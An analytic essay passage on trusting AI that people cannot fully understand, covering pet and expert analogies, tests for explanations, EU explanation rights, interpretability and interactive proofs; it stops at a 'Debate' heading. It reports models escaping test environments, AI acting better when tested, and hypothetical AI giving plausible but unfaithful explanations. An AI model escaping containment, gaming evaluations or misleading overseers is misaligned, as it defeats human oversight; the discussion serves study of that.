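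Klee objects to being in the position of a pet even when the owner is good, so his complaint doesn't imply that Jasper's trust is misplaced. The pancreas patient could object in the same way to an AI that put survival ahead of her wish to live without insulin. To respect her wishes, somebody has to ask her, and she has to understand the options well enough to answer, but she doesn't need to understand how the AI estimated her chances.

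The best defense of the pet comparison is that people may be unable to follow some reasoning, however patiently anyone explains it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made this point at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said that machines may come to understand things that human brains cannot, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. If he is right, then on those matters people can either act without understanding or go without the benefit. The differences between people and dogs would not remove that choice, but they would give people other ways to protect themselves.

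### Patients and the experts they rely on

Hospital patients already use some of these protections. A woman whose surgeon proposes an ordinary operation that involves no AI may not understand most of his reasons. She couldn't read her scans or say why he prefers one technique to another, but few people would say she is wrong to trust him.

The philosopher John Hardwig explained why in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to believe that an expert has it. Lewis similarly called authority a kind of evidence that people rely on for most of what they believe about history and geography.

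Much of the patient's confidence rests on institutions. Other surgeons can read the same scans and object, a licensing body has tested her surgeon, and a court can question him if something goes wrong. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes this social trust from the interpersonal trust between friends. He observes that a room full of strangers can sit together without fear of attack, but a room full of chimpanzees could not. He expects people to confuse the two kinds of trust when they deal with AI, treating a company's service as a friend, and he expects companies to exploit the confusion. The pet comparison could encourage that mistake, because a dog's trust in its owner is personal, while a chatbot's user is relying on a business.

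The patient, unlike the dog, could find out if a second surgeon disagreed with hers or if the licensing body had struck him off, and she could then change her mind. Her trust depends, at least roughly, on how trustworthy he is, though she understands little of what he knows. So the evidence reading is wrong if it requires everyone who trusts an AI to understand it, because it can be enough that competent and independent people do.

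People who vouch for a surgeon or a system have to be independent, because ten reviewers who have all accepted the manufacturer's account of its software provide little more assurance than one. They also have to understand what they are vouching for. A colleague who backs the surgeon has usually considered the surgeon's reasons, while experts on the pancreas system can vouch only for its results. The patient's case therefore supports trust in systems that a few specialists can follow with effort much more than it supports trust in systems that none of them can follow.

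### People who trust dogs

People rely on dogs even though dogs cannot explain themselves. Silberzahn (2023), in *What a dog can teach you about the dangers of AI*, notes that people fear AI because it cannot explain its results, yet they have used dogs for thousands of years without knowing how a dog's intelligence works. He calls the dog an artificial being because humans bred it from the wolf. Scientific American compares dog training to reinforcement learning. An owner teaches a dog to sit by giving it a treat when it does, and engineers reward a system for the behaviour they want.

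Wood bases a fuller argument on this likeness, mainly about war, where a mistake can kill within seconds. He wants soldiers to see themselves as an AI's handlers rather than its users. Even a well-trained and highly reliable dog or AI can do something nobody wanted. Training also shapes how each does a task. A gun dog told to fetch runs flat out with little regard for obstacles, while a guide dog first makes sure its owner is in no danger.

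Wood argues that trust in such partners comes from familiarity more than transparency. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave the way they do. Tank commanders sense that something is wrong with their vehicle before they can say what it is. On this view, a handler needs a feel for when an AI is likely to go wrong, but doesn't need to know how it makes decisions.

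Wood would have her get that feel by working with the system from the start. She would learn what data it trained on, watch its mistakes and try to trick it into making more. Then she would go into the field with it, decide when to "take off the leash", and take responsibility for the result. Afterwards she would help the technicians find out what had gone wrong. He thinks an army can't buy a finished AI and expect to use it well, just as a stranger can't buy a trained dog and expect it to obey.

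The example of the pet owners shows that familiarity produces trust, but not that the trust is well placed. Wood partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that owners can often tell when something is wrong with their animals but are not always as good at predicting behaviour, which also takes some technical knowledge. He also accepts that explanations could either help a handler who already knows her system or lull her into ignoring her instincts, and that only research on real teams can show which happens.

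His handler also understands a good deal. Someone who knows what an AI learned from, where it fails and how its engineers correct it may not know how it computes an answer, but the system is partly intelligible to her in ways that matter for her job. Wood's argument works against a demand for complete transparency, but much less well against a demand for the kind of understanding that his own training programme would provide.

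Wood grants several differences between dogs and machines. A fault in one AI can spread across a network to many weapons, while a dog's mistake stays with that dog. Animals go wrong because of fear or frenzy, and AI systems because of programming errors, enemy interference or corrupted data, so handlers must watch for different signs. A dog's mistake is usually specific to its situation, but an AI's may reveal a fault in the whole system. Wood also expects less moral trust between soldiers and machines, because he finds it unclear how an AI could be sincere in the way a dog can.

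Attachment to robots is a further difficulty because armies want expendable machines. Wood cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who, in tears, carried a broken robot into the repair shop and asked whether "Scooby-Doo" could be put back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing each handler with a program that can move from one body to another, so that the handler keeps the same partner when a body is lost.

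Other differences between dogs and AI weaken the analogy more. A handler can physically restrain a dog, and one dog can do only so much damage. AI developers have had more trouble containing their models. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July 2026 that their models had escaped closed test environments and hacked into other systems. A handler may also see a dog stiffen before it lunges and pull it back, whereas software can finish thousands of actions before anyone notices the first.

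Because AI models can be copied, a manufacturer can replace the model on every machine overnight, leaving the handler familiar with a system that no longer exists. But copying also makes it easy to test a model repeatedly from the same starting state, which a dog trainer cannot do because the animal's memory can't be erased between trials.

The lack of a shared history with AI is harder to make up for. Dogs and humans are both mammals, with similar ways of feeling pain and fear, and people have been breeding dogs to live with them for a very long time. The oldest dog that Silberzahn mentions lived about 16,000 years ago. The blogger rob137 (2026), in *Young man, in mathematics you don’t understand things*, acknowledges that dogs earned their place over millennia while AI models are doing it in years, but he expects the gap in trust to close and suggests that people may simply need to get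 used to AI. They probably will, but that wouldn't show that AI is trustworthy, since dogs get used to bad owners too. Familiarity helps people judge dogs partly because the behavior they recognize has causes they also recognize. A language model's friendliness and apparent honesty may not have those causes.

A handler can reasonably rely on a limited system because she is familiar with it, as long as someone can stop it and she has often seen it succeed and fail in similar conditions. Familiarity should also make her aware of the limits of her experience since, as Wood says, nobody who really knows a system assumes it will behave as usual in a new environment. A surgeon who knew the pancreas AI as well as a good handler knows her animal would hesitate over its advice on the 34-year-old patient.

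### When humans are the weaker party

None of this helps much with an AI more capable than its handlers. Several writers have therefore asked what would happen if humans took the animals' place, and some used less comforting comparisons than pets.

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) point out that humans love some animals and eat others. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* proposes a "Shepherd Test" of how a powerful AI treats weaker agents. In one example, a household robot is rewarded only for how well the home runs, and has to decide whether to help a faulty toy robot or keep a simulated pet from its charger. The test looks for an AI that cares for weaker agents, controls them, uses them for its own ends, and can justify all this morally. Bouneffouf et al. hope an AI that passes would see the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it.

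Their formula does not guarantee that. It sets high thresholds for control, use and self-preservation but requires only "bounded" care, and it leaves out the ability to justify anything. An AI could meet it by treating humans roughly as a farmer treats sheep. The proposal is more useful as a reminder that pets are a flattering example. Hinton made the same point in Tenerife when he said that people think they are cleverer than chickens and so give chickens no rights.

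In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer assumes that the stronger party wants to serve the weaker one and asks what good service would look like. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans do what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts, and writes a series of short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

In one memoir, the humans get such deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed them on vast farms and release them beside the ant colonies to spear them. They usually kill the anteater before it does much harm. The ants would be horrified if they understood, but they cannot conceive of an anteater farm. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a deadly fungus arrives, the humans can lead infected ants away from the nest, but they may not make an antifungal drug, and many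 colonies collapse.

In these two stories, the ants cannot find out that their human servants are betraying them unless the servants' reasoning is intelligible to them. But if a rule strictly requires intelligibility, the ants die of a disease that the servants could have cured. The rule might not even prevent betrayal, because, as Conitzer notes, the humans could still use permitted actions to steer ants toward anteaters and then claim their reward for the rescue.

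A third group of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. A "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" decides, after some controversy, that the ants would like to travel in spaceships at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand spaceships would no longer be ants. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them, as a pet owner does.

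Conitzer concedes that many researchers may have a less extreme AI in mind. It might be ahead of humans in every field, but people could still contribute usefully to decisions if they worked hard and had help. Or it might know everything about physics and brains but not what it is like to be human, in which case people might still have something to tell it. But he doubts that anyone can be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding, because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after developing it. Lacking an intuitive grasp of something, however, is a much milder handicap than being unable to form the idea of it. Physicists can still calculate with quantum theory and test its predictions, which no ant could do for an antifungal drug.

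Hinton's best-known proposal depends on the stronger party's feelings. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported that Hinton argued at a Las Vegas conference that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". He called a mother and her baby the only model people have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The baby understands nothing about its mother's decisions, but she comes when it cries. ABC Color reports his answer to the worry that such an AI might rewrite its code to remove the instinct. He said a mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

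If this worked, the AI would have the goodwill that Hatherley and Baron think machines lack, and it would deserve trust without being intelligible. But it would be hard to find out whether it had worked. Hinton warned in Tenerife that an AI might notice it is being tested and behave better until the test ends. He called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. He added that he didn't think people had much time left to intervene while they still understood these systems. Unlike a baby, which doesn't design its mother, people by his account need to understand AI while they are building it, even if they could safely stop once it cared for them.

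Critics also doubt that there is a maternal instinct to copy. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, cites research suggesting that mothers often learn to bond with their babies over time, and notes that many feel no immediate connection. This weakens Hinton's word "instinct" more than his proposal, since learned care might be easier to reproduce by training. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) takes a similar approach. It argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, and aims for care that a network learns early and that later rewards cannot override. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that nobody has a reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our*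 quotes Hinton himself calling his idea "the best I can do here, so far".

The online essay *What Success Might Look Like* describes Alice, who runs a company whose AI, SuperMind, works at a level she cannot comprehend. Each morning a copy of SuperMind called Bob shows her models and demonstrations of what the company has done overnight, and she makes the main decisions. She needs to know how SuperMind's results affect the parts of the world she recognises, but not how it achieves them. The essay compares her to a consumer who could never build the products she uses but can often tell when they don't work.

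Alice is not the only one who checks Bob. A human called Charlie questions Bob regularly, but according to the essay, Charlie could never catch a superintelligence bent on deceiving him. Other AIs, built by a different company, are meant to do that. Alice is therefore more like the surgical patient than the dog, except that her second opinions also come from AIs whose reasoning she cannot follow. If the AIs shared a fault or an interest, she could learn little from their agreement. The essay assumes that engineers have already solved the technical problem of making AI follow human aims, so it describes a world worth aiming for but offers no evidence that anyone can build it.

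Judging SuperMind by its effects would work well if it were a broken product, but badly in a case like the anteater farm in Conitzer's story. The ants saw the effects they cared about, which were humans rushing to their defence and dead anteaters, but they didn't know the one fact that would have changed their minds. Bob's demonstrations protect Alice only if they include every such fact in a form she can understand.

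## What intelligibility would demand

Alice needs Bob's account to be complete, understandable to her, and true to what SuperMind actually did. She also needs some way to detect when it doesn't match what SuperMind did. These four needs can serve as tests of any explanation an AI gives, and an explanation can pass any three and still fail the fourth.

### Four tests

Suppose a company is testing a heart-failure drug in a trial with 4,000 patients. Half take the drug and half take a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. An independent committee of doctors and statisticians reviews the results as they come in and can stop the trial. Halfway through, an AI that reads the same results advises the committee to stop, on the grounds that the drug is damaging patients' livers. The committee could deprive many people of a good treatment by following mistaken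 advice, or let patients die by ignoring correct advice.

The committee can put four tests to the AI's explanation:

- *Understanding*: a named audience can follow it.
- *Faithfulness*: it matches what actually produced the advice.
- *Sufficiency*: it omits nothing that would change the audience's decision.
- *Checkability*: the audience could detect a false explanation, even without understanding everything behind it.

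Suppose the AI prints out every line of the calculation that produced its advice, several million in all. The committee can rerun the calculation to check whether anyone has altered a line, but no member can say why the trial should stop. The printout therefore fails the requirement that they understand the reasoning.

Now suppose the AI writes that twelve patients on the drug have dangerous liver readings, against two on the dummy pill. The figures are correct, and the committee would stop the trial because of them alone. But the AI actually advised stopping because several hospitals had been sending in their paperwork late, which in its training data often happened shortly before a trial closed. If the committee deletes the liver readings and runs the system again, the system still advises stopping, which shows that the advice didn't depend on them. This explanation is understandable, sufficient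 and checkable, but unfaithful.

An explanation can also be faithful and still mislead. In another version of the case, the AI did rely on the liver readings, and the committee can confirm this by rerunning the system. The explanation fails only on sufficiency, because it omits that all twelve patients were taking the same antifungal medicine, which the AI never considered. If the committee had known this, it would have barred that medicine and let the trial go on.

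Finally, suppose the AI reports that a faint change in patients' heart tracings predicts sudden death within a year. The report is correct, the change did produce the AI's advice, and no other fact would alter the committee's decision. But cardiologists can't see the change, nobody has died yet, and the company that owns the system won't let outsiders run it. The committee therefore can't tell whether the report came from a working system or a broken one that could have produced the same sentence.

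Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the decision its audience faces. The liver figures were enough for deciding about this trial, but anyone deciding whether to use the AI in the next trial would want to know about the late paperwork.

Researchers can measure understanding by asking people to make predictions. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) discuss the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's criterion of simulatability, which a model meets if a person can easily predict its output for a given input. They prefer a less demanding criterion, under which a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing one input would change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. For example, some programs judge whether a piece of writing is favourable by adding up a weight for each of several thousand words. A person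 couldn't do the sum in their head but could look up any word's weight to see which way it pushes the result.

Researchers can also test faithfulness by removing the factor that an explanation cites and seeing whether the output changes. They can test checkability by mixing false explanations with true ones and counting how many of the false ones the audience catches. Sufficiency is harder to test because the tester has to know which facts the explanation left out. In the trial, for example, somebody would have to think of the antifungal medicine.

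### Mechanism, reasons, plan and aims

People who ask for an explanation may want to know how the system works, why it gave this particular advice, what it will do next, or what it is trying to achieve. Answering one of these questions may do little to answer the others.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel divides knowledge of how a system works into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, the rule that turns the program's inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Engineers have structural but not functional transparency when they can read all the code that trains a neural network but don't know what rule the network has learned. Run transparency would matter if one hospital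 in the trial had reported its liver readings in a different unit and the program had loaded them without converting them. The algorithm and the code could both be correct, and only a record of that run would reveal the mistake.

Knowing the general rule a model follows can reveal errors even when its test results are good. Weld and Bansal describe a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It added up 56 effects, so doctors could inspect a graph of each one. According to the graph for asthma, having the disease *lowered* a patient's risk. Caruana's team concluded that asthma patients had probably survived more often because they got prompt and aggressive treatment. The model was very accurate on its test data, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthmatic who had not had that treatment. The graph was faithful and doctors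 could understand it, but it was sufficient only for readers who already knew something about how hospitals treat asthma.

A committee deciding about one trial may care less about the general rule than about why the AI gave this piece of advice. Weld and Bansal report from research in psychology that people who want an explanation are usually asking a contrastive question, "Why P rather than Q?" If a program labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, a blue bird, pointing to the colour explains why it didn't choose a chickadee, but not why it didn't choose a pair of blue jeans. Similarly, the liver readings might explain why the AI advised stopping the trial rather than continuing it, but not why it advised stopping rather than halving the dose. An explainer who misjudges which alternative the committee has in mind can give a true answer that doesn't help the committee.

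An AI's plan matters when it acts as well as advises. Suppose the system could halt the trial itself by writing to the hospitals, recalling the pills and moving patients to other drugs. The committee would then need to know the later steps and which of them were irreversible, and it could not learn either from the liver readings.

An AI's aims are the hardest thing to learn about from explanations of single decisions. Weld and Bansal point out that even perfect performance may not be enough if the way it is measured is flawed. An AI that learned to match past committees' decisions perfectly might also learn to stop trials whenever the sponsor was short of money, and it might cite a real medical concern each time. An investigator would be more likely to find the pattern by comparing the AI's advice across many trials, or by examining its internal workings, than by reading any one explanation.

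### What produced the advice and what justifies it

The late-paperwork case separates two meanings of "reason", which Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish using terms from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. In one of their examples, a man who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease donates blood because the donation service will test it and tell him the result. That motive explains his donation but doesn't justify exposing other patients to his blood when his own doctor could have tested him.

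Some argue that people affected by an AI's decision need normative reasons, and compare this with appeals in American federal courts. An appeals judge examines whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound, and doesn't try to find out what the trial judge was actually thinking.

On their view, common explanation software offers neither sort of reason. LIME's simple model is accurate only near a single case, as a straight line can touch a curve at one point and miss it elsewhere. The factors the software reports to one rejected loan applicant may therefore be wrong for another. They don't show what produced the model's decision, and a technical approximation isn't a reliable guide to what is morally relevant.

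A perfectly transparent rule would not be enough either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, otherwise fair system for allocating donor organs that also lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People should not trust this system, even though they could all understand it. Like Robbins, Babic and colleagues want reasons for the decision itself. They conclude that people can trust a reliable model whose decisions they can justify, even if nobody can explain how it works.

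This fits the late-paperwork case well. Twelve dangerous readings against two are a good reason to stop the trial, whatever produced the advice, and the committee can act on them with a clear conscience. A justification therefore has to be understandable and sufficient, and the committee has to be able to check its facts, but it doesn't have to be faithful to what produced the advice.

The argument is weaker when people can't see the normative reasons for themselves. In the heart-tracing case, the only reason the committee could give for stopping is that the system has usually been right, which may be a good reason. Many of the examples in *Justifiability and AI* concern how to share something scarce fairly, which people can argue about without the AI. But they can't use moral reasoning to work out whether a faint change in a heart tracing predicts death, because that is a question of fact.

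Motives also matter because they affect later decisions. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that an appeals court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. A bribed judge may reach the right verdict and defend it well, but he should not hear another case. Likewise, an AI that treats late paperwork as a sign of danger will misjudge a safe trial that falls behind on its forms. People can judge a single recommendation by its justification alone, but to rely on a system's future advice, they need either a faithful account of what produces it or enough testing to compensate for the lack of one.

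Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate writing the justification, because they see moral reasoning as a human task. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, define justifiability as an algorithm's own ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. An AI with that ability could be very useful to the committee, but it would also choose which considerations to mention. A skilled advocate could argue persuasively for either stopping or continuing the trial, so the committee would need some assurance that the AI had left out nothing important.

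### Who has to understand

Cheon lists five roles that people play around a decision-making system, and says one person can play several. In the drug trial, the software company is the developer, the committee members are the users, and the drug's manufacturer is the managing user, who decides to adopt the system. The patients are the decision-recipients, and the agency that approves medicines is the regulator. Cheon argues that developers can build a reliable system without making it explicable, and that regulators may ask for explanations mainly on behalf of the people affected.

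The same test can require different things for different audiences. One patient in a drug trial could barely climb the stairs before it began and now walks to the shops. She suspects she is taking the real drug and doesn't want to lose it.

| Test | The committee | The patient |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Members can predict what the AI would advise if three of the liver readings turned out to be laboratory errors. | She can say in her own words what the drug might do to her and why the trial has stopped. |
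| Faithfulness | The advice changes when a statistician removes the liver readings and reruns the system. | Her doctor gives her the reason the committee actually acted on, rather than a more comforting one. |
| Sufficiency | The explanation leaves out nothing that would lead members to continue, lower the dose or exclude one group of patients. | She learns whatever would affect her next step, such as her own liver results and what else she could take. |
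| Checkability | Members can open the patient records and ask an outside statistician to repeat the analysis. | She can see her own test results and consult a doctor who has no ties to the manufacturer. |

The committee can't give her its explanation while the trial is running, even if she could follow it, because patients and doctors who knew which group was doing better might change their behaviour and spoil the comparison. Until it ends, other people have to understand the evidence for her.

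Each of those people has skills that Alice lacks, but something is lost each time the explanation goes to someone further from her. Committee members can follow the medical argument, but they don't know how she would weigh being able to walk against a small risk to her liver. A liver specialist they call in might think of the antifungal medicine but would know even less about her, and would not fall ill if the advice was wrong. An auditor usually examines a sample of a system's past outputs, perhaps before Alice's trial begins, and so may never see the recommendation that affects her. A person working with a second AI might follow a much harder argument than any unaided expert could but, like Alice, would be relying on an AI's account of it.

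The committee can recover some of what is lost if it asks patients, before the trial starts, which risks they would accept and for how much benefit. The patients could answer without understanding anything about the software.

### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The fullest interpretation of that phrase is in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent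 her a score that indicated very good credit.

The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. Nor can it refuse to explain because the system is complex. The Austrian court might find it enough for the firm to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to Weld and Bansal's what-if criterion.

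The ruling therefore covers understanding by the affected person, and its words "actually applied" cover faithfulness. It partly covers sufficiency, because the explanation has to let her give her view and contest the decision effectively.

It does much less to make explanations checkable. The Austrian court had asked whether she must receive enough information to find out if the explanation was true. Its expert thought she should get the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores covering the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice did not require that. It pointed out that she has a separate right to check that the data about her are correct, but a company can still misdescribe the calculation it runs on correct data. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a court or a data protection authority, which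 decides how much she may see. Data protection authorities can also demand whatever information they need for their investigations, so officials are better placed than she is to catch a false explanation.

The EU's AI Act adds two provisions. The first, Article 13, protects organisations that use high-risk AI systems. Makers must design these systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear, complete and correct instructions. This covers understanding by professional users, and sufficiency to the extent that proper use requires it. But correct instructions for a system don't guarantee a faithful explanation of a particular output, and most of the checking is covered in other parts of the Act.

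Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people seriously affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a human makes using an AI's output. The explanation must be understandable and, because it has to include the main elements, sufficient to some degree. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the explanation to be faithful to the system's internal workings, so a bank could perhaps comply by giving mostly normative reasons for refusing a loan, as long as it was honest about the part the AI played. It also doesn't help the applicant check what the bank tells her.

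The two articles apply from different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 13. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws in Annex I already regulate. Article 86 is outside the postponed part, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the amended timetable that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until the later dates, so it is unclear how much anyone can claim under Article 86 before then. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt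 from the high-risk duties unless their makers significantly change the design.

The pancreas patient would probably have neither right to an explanation. The GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions, and her surgeons make this one. Article 86 covers only systems under Annex III, and the AI would probably fall under Annex I as a medical device. She would have to rely instead on the ordinary medical rules about informed consent. The patient in the drug trial would be in much the same position, since a committee decides and its decision concerns the whole trial.

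### Models that teach people about themselves

The law leaves explanations to companies, but a language model can help explain itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should behave like good teachers. In agentic interpretability, a model holds an extended conversation with a person, works out what she knows and where she is confused, and offers help she hasn't asked for. The aim is to help her form a better mental model of the AI, a picture of how it works that she can reason with. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" interpretability, which doesn't need the model's help.

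In the drug trial, the AI might notice that one cardiologist keeps asking about dosage and explain why it didn't recommend halving the dose. It might take a statistician through the numbers and give a lay member of the committee a comparison with a familiar medicine. Each would get an answer to her own question, which a single written report could hardly provide. This makes the method promising for understanding. It may also help with sufficiency, because people can keep asking until they are satisfied, though they can't always tell what they have failed to ask about.

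Agentic interpretability does little by itself to make a model's explanations faithful or checkable, because it depends on the model's cooperation. A model that knows what a committee member finds convincing is better placed both to teach her and to mislead her. Kim and colleagues accept that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for a deceptive model, and that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they saw this as a chance for people to catch up, though it is uncertain how long that chance will last.

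The problem remains even when the model is not deceptive. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that the resulting interpretation may be fluent but unfaithful, and that it depends on the path the conversation takes. Two committee members who asked different questions might form different pictures of the same system, and neither could easily repeat the other's conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end for people to compare and criticise. A summary would help the members notice where they disagree, but it would still be the model's own account.

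They also suggest that researchers could rely less on cooperation by questioning a model while altering its internal workings, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with the researchers' changes. In the drug trial, an engineer could suppress whatever part of the model responds to liver readings, and the committee could check whether the advice changed as the model's explanation implied. But the engineer would first have to find that part, which would require the inspective methods that conversation was supposed to make less necessary.

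## Formal results on explaining to a weaker reasoner

A model explaining itself to people has to start from something they already know. If it knows far more than they do, finding that starting point may take more time than is available. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) treats explanation as a search for common ground and concludes that it can fail even when both parties are honest, rational and want it to succeed.

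### Explanation as a search

One example is an engineer who has to explain a diagnostic program to a doctor. The program is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision rules. The doctor would grasp the idea quickly if the engineer compared it to seeking second opinions, but the engineer may not think of that and may spend the whole meeting on mathematics.

Truong and colleagues represent a person's knowledge as a network of concepts, with links between those that fit together. The explainer's network contains N_R concepts, including a target that the listener lacks, and the two parties share N_K concepts. To explain the target, the explainer must find a shared concept and show the path of links from it to the target. The explainer tries one concept at a time. Each attempt has a cost, and success brings a benefit, B. The parties stop when the next attempt would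 cost more than they expect to gain.

Most of the conditions favour success. Every concept in the explainer's network links directly to every other, so one shared concept is always enough, and the listener accepts any path, however long. Both parties know the size of the explainer's network and communicate perfectly, but they don't know which concepts they share, or how many. If they never gave up, they would need N_R / (N_K + 1) attempts on average.

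Suppose the pancreas AI is trying to explain a texture it has found in a scan, and its network contains only nine other concepts. The surgeon knows two of the nine, scarring after inflammation and the way fluid collects behind a blocked duct. The AI would need an average of 10/3, or about 3.3, attempts to find one of them. The surgeon thinks a successful explanation is worth 50 minutes of her time, and each attempt takes 11 minutes. She has no idea how many of the nine she knows, so she treats every number from zero to nine as equally likely.

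| Attempt | Her estimate of its chance of success | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 2 | 25 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Second | 1 in 3 | 16.7 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Third | 1 in 4 | 12.5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Fourth | 1 in 5 | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |

Her estimate falls because each failure suggests that she and the AI have less in common than she had hoped. After three failures, a fourth attempt is not worth her time. About 42% of the time, the first three attempts all miss the two shared concepts, and the explanation fails even though a good one existed, nobody lied and both parties chose sensibly. Truong and colleagues' printed formula for the second attempt contains a slip, but their rule for updating beliefs gives the 1 in 3 shown here.

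The surgeon would have done better if she had known that she shared exactly two of the nine concepts. Her first attempt would have had a 2 in 9 chance of success and an expected benefit of 11.1 minutes, slightly more than the time it would take. Each miss would have raised her estimate of the next attempt's chance, so she would have continued and succeeded by the eighth attempt at the latest. Truong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with 300 concepts and an expected overlap of ten. The expected benefit of continuing rose for a while before falling when the parties were fairly sure of the overlap, but it fell from the start when they were less sure.

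### How far the result reaches

Truong and colleagues argue that explanation must be harder in real life because they studied the easiest case. In some respects it is harder, since real explanations often need several shared concepts at once and people lose track of long ones. But it could also be easier, because a good teacher asks questions, while their explainer picks concepts blindly. If the AI asked the surgeon whether she had treated inflammation of the pancreas, it might learn from her answer which of several concepts she already knows.

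They also conclude that greater expertise makes an AI harder to understand, but this follows only if the number of shared concepts stays the same. With 100 concepts, the average search takes 33 attempts if two are shared, but 3.3, as before, if 29 are. An AI that learns from human writing presumably picks up many shared concepts, although its most valuable discoveries may lie far from them.

The larger problem is that the model doesn't justify the word "inevitable". The surgeon gave up because the explanation wasn't worth more than 50 minutes to her. A hospital that planned to use the system on thousands of patients could pay a team to spend a year looking for an explanation and then teach it to every surgeon. The model therefore shows that explanation may not be worth the time of the people present, which is a much weaker result than impossibility.

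Users can still reject advice when an explanation fails, as Truong and colleagues recognise. They also warn that a language model's fluent but spurious explanations could win the model undeserved trust. They suggest that AI systems should earn trust as calculators have, by being right repeatedly in a particular field.

In one model, a surgeon either gets an explanation from an AI or has to decide whether to trust the AI without one. Theoretical computer scientists have studied another option, testing a claim without understanding why it is true.

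### Interactive proofs

Suppose a colour-blind man has two pens that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the pens really were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers he has excellent evidence that the pens differ, but he still doesn't know what red looks like, or even which pen is red.

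*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The protocol must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. It must also be sound, meaning no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

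The computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that such protocols work for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Some of these problems might take exponentially long to solve, but the verifier can still check a prover's answer in a reasonable time.

Shamir's theorem applies only to tasks with exact mathematical definitions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the result does not hold in general when the computation must consult a "black box", such as a person who judges whether a contract clause is fair. The verifier cannot inspect the rules that person judges by, as it can the rules of arithmetic. One way around this is to make two provers compete.

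### Debate

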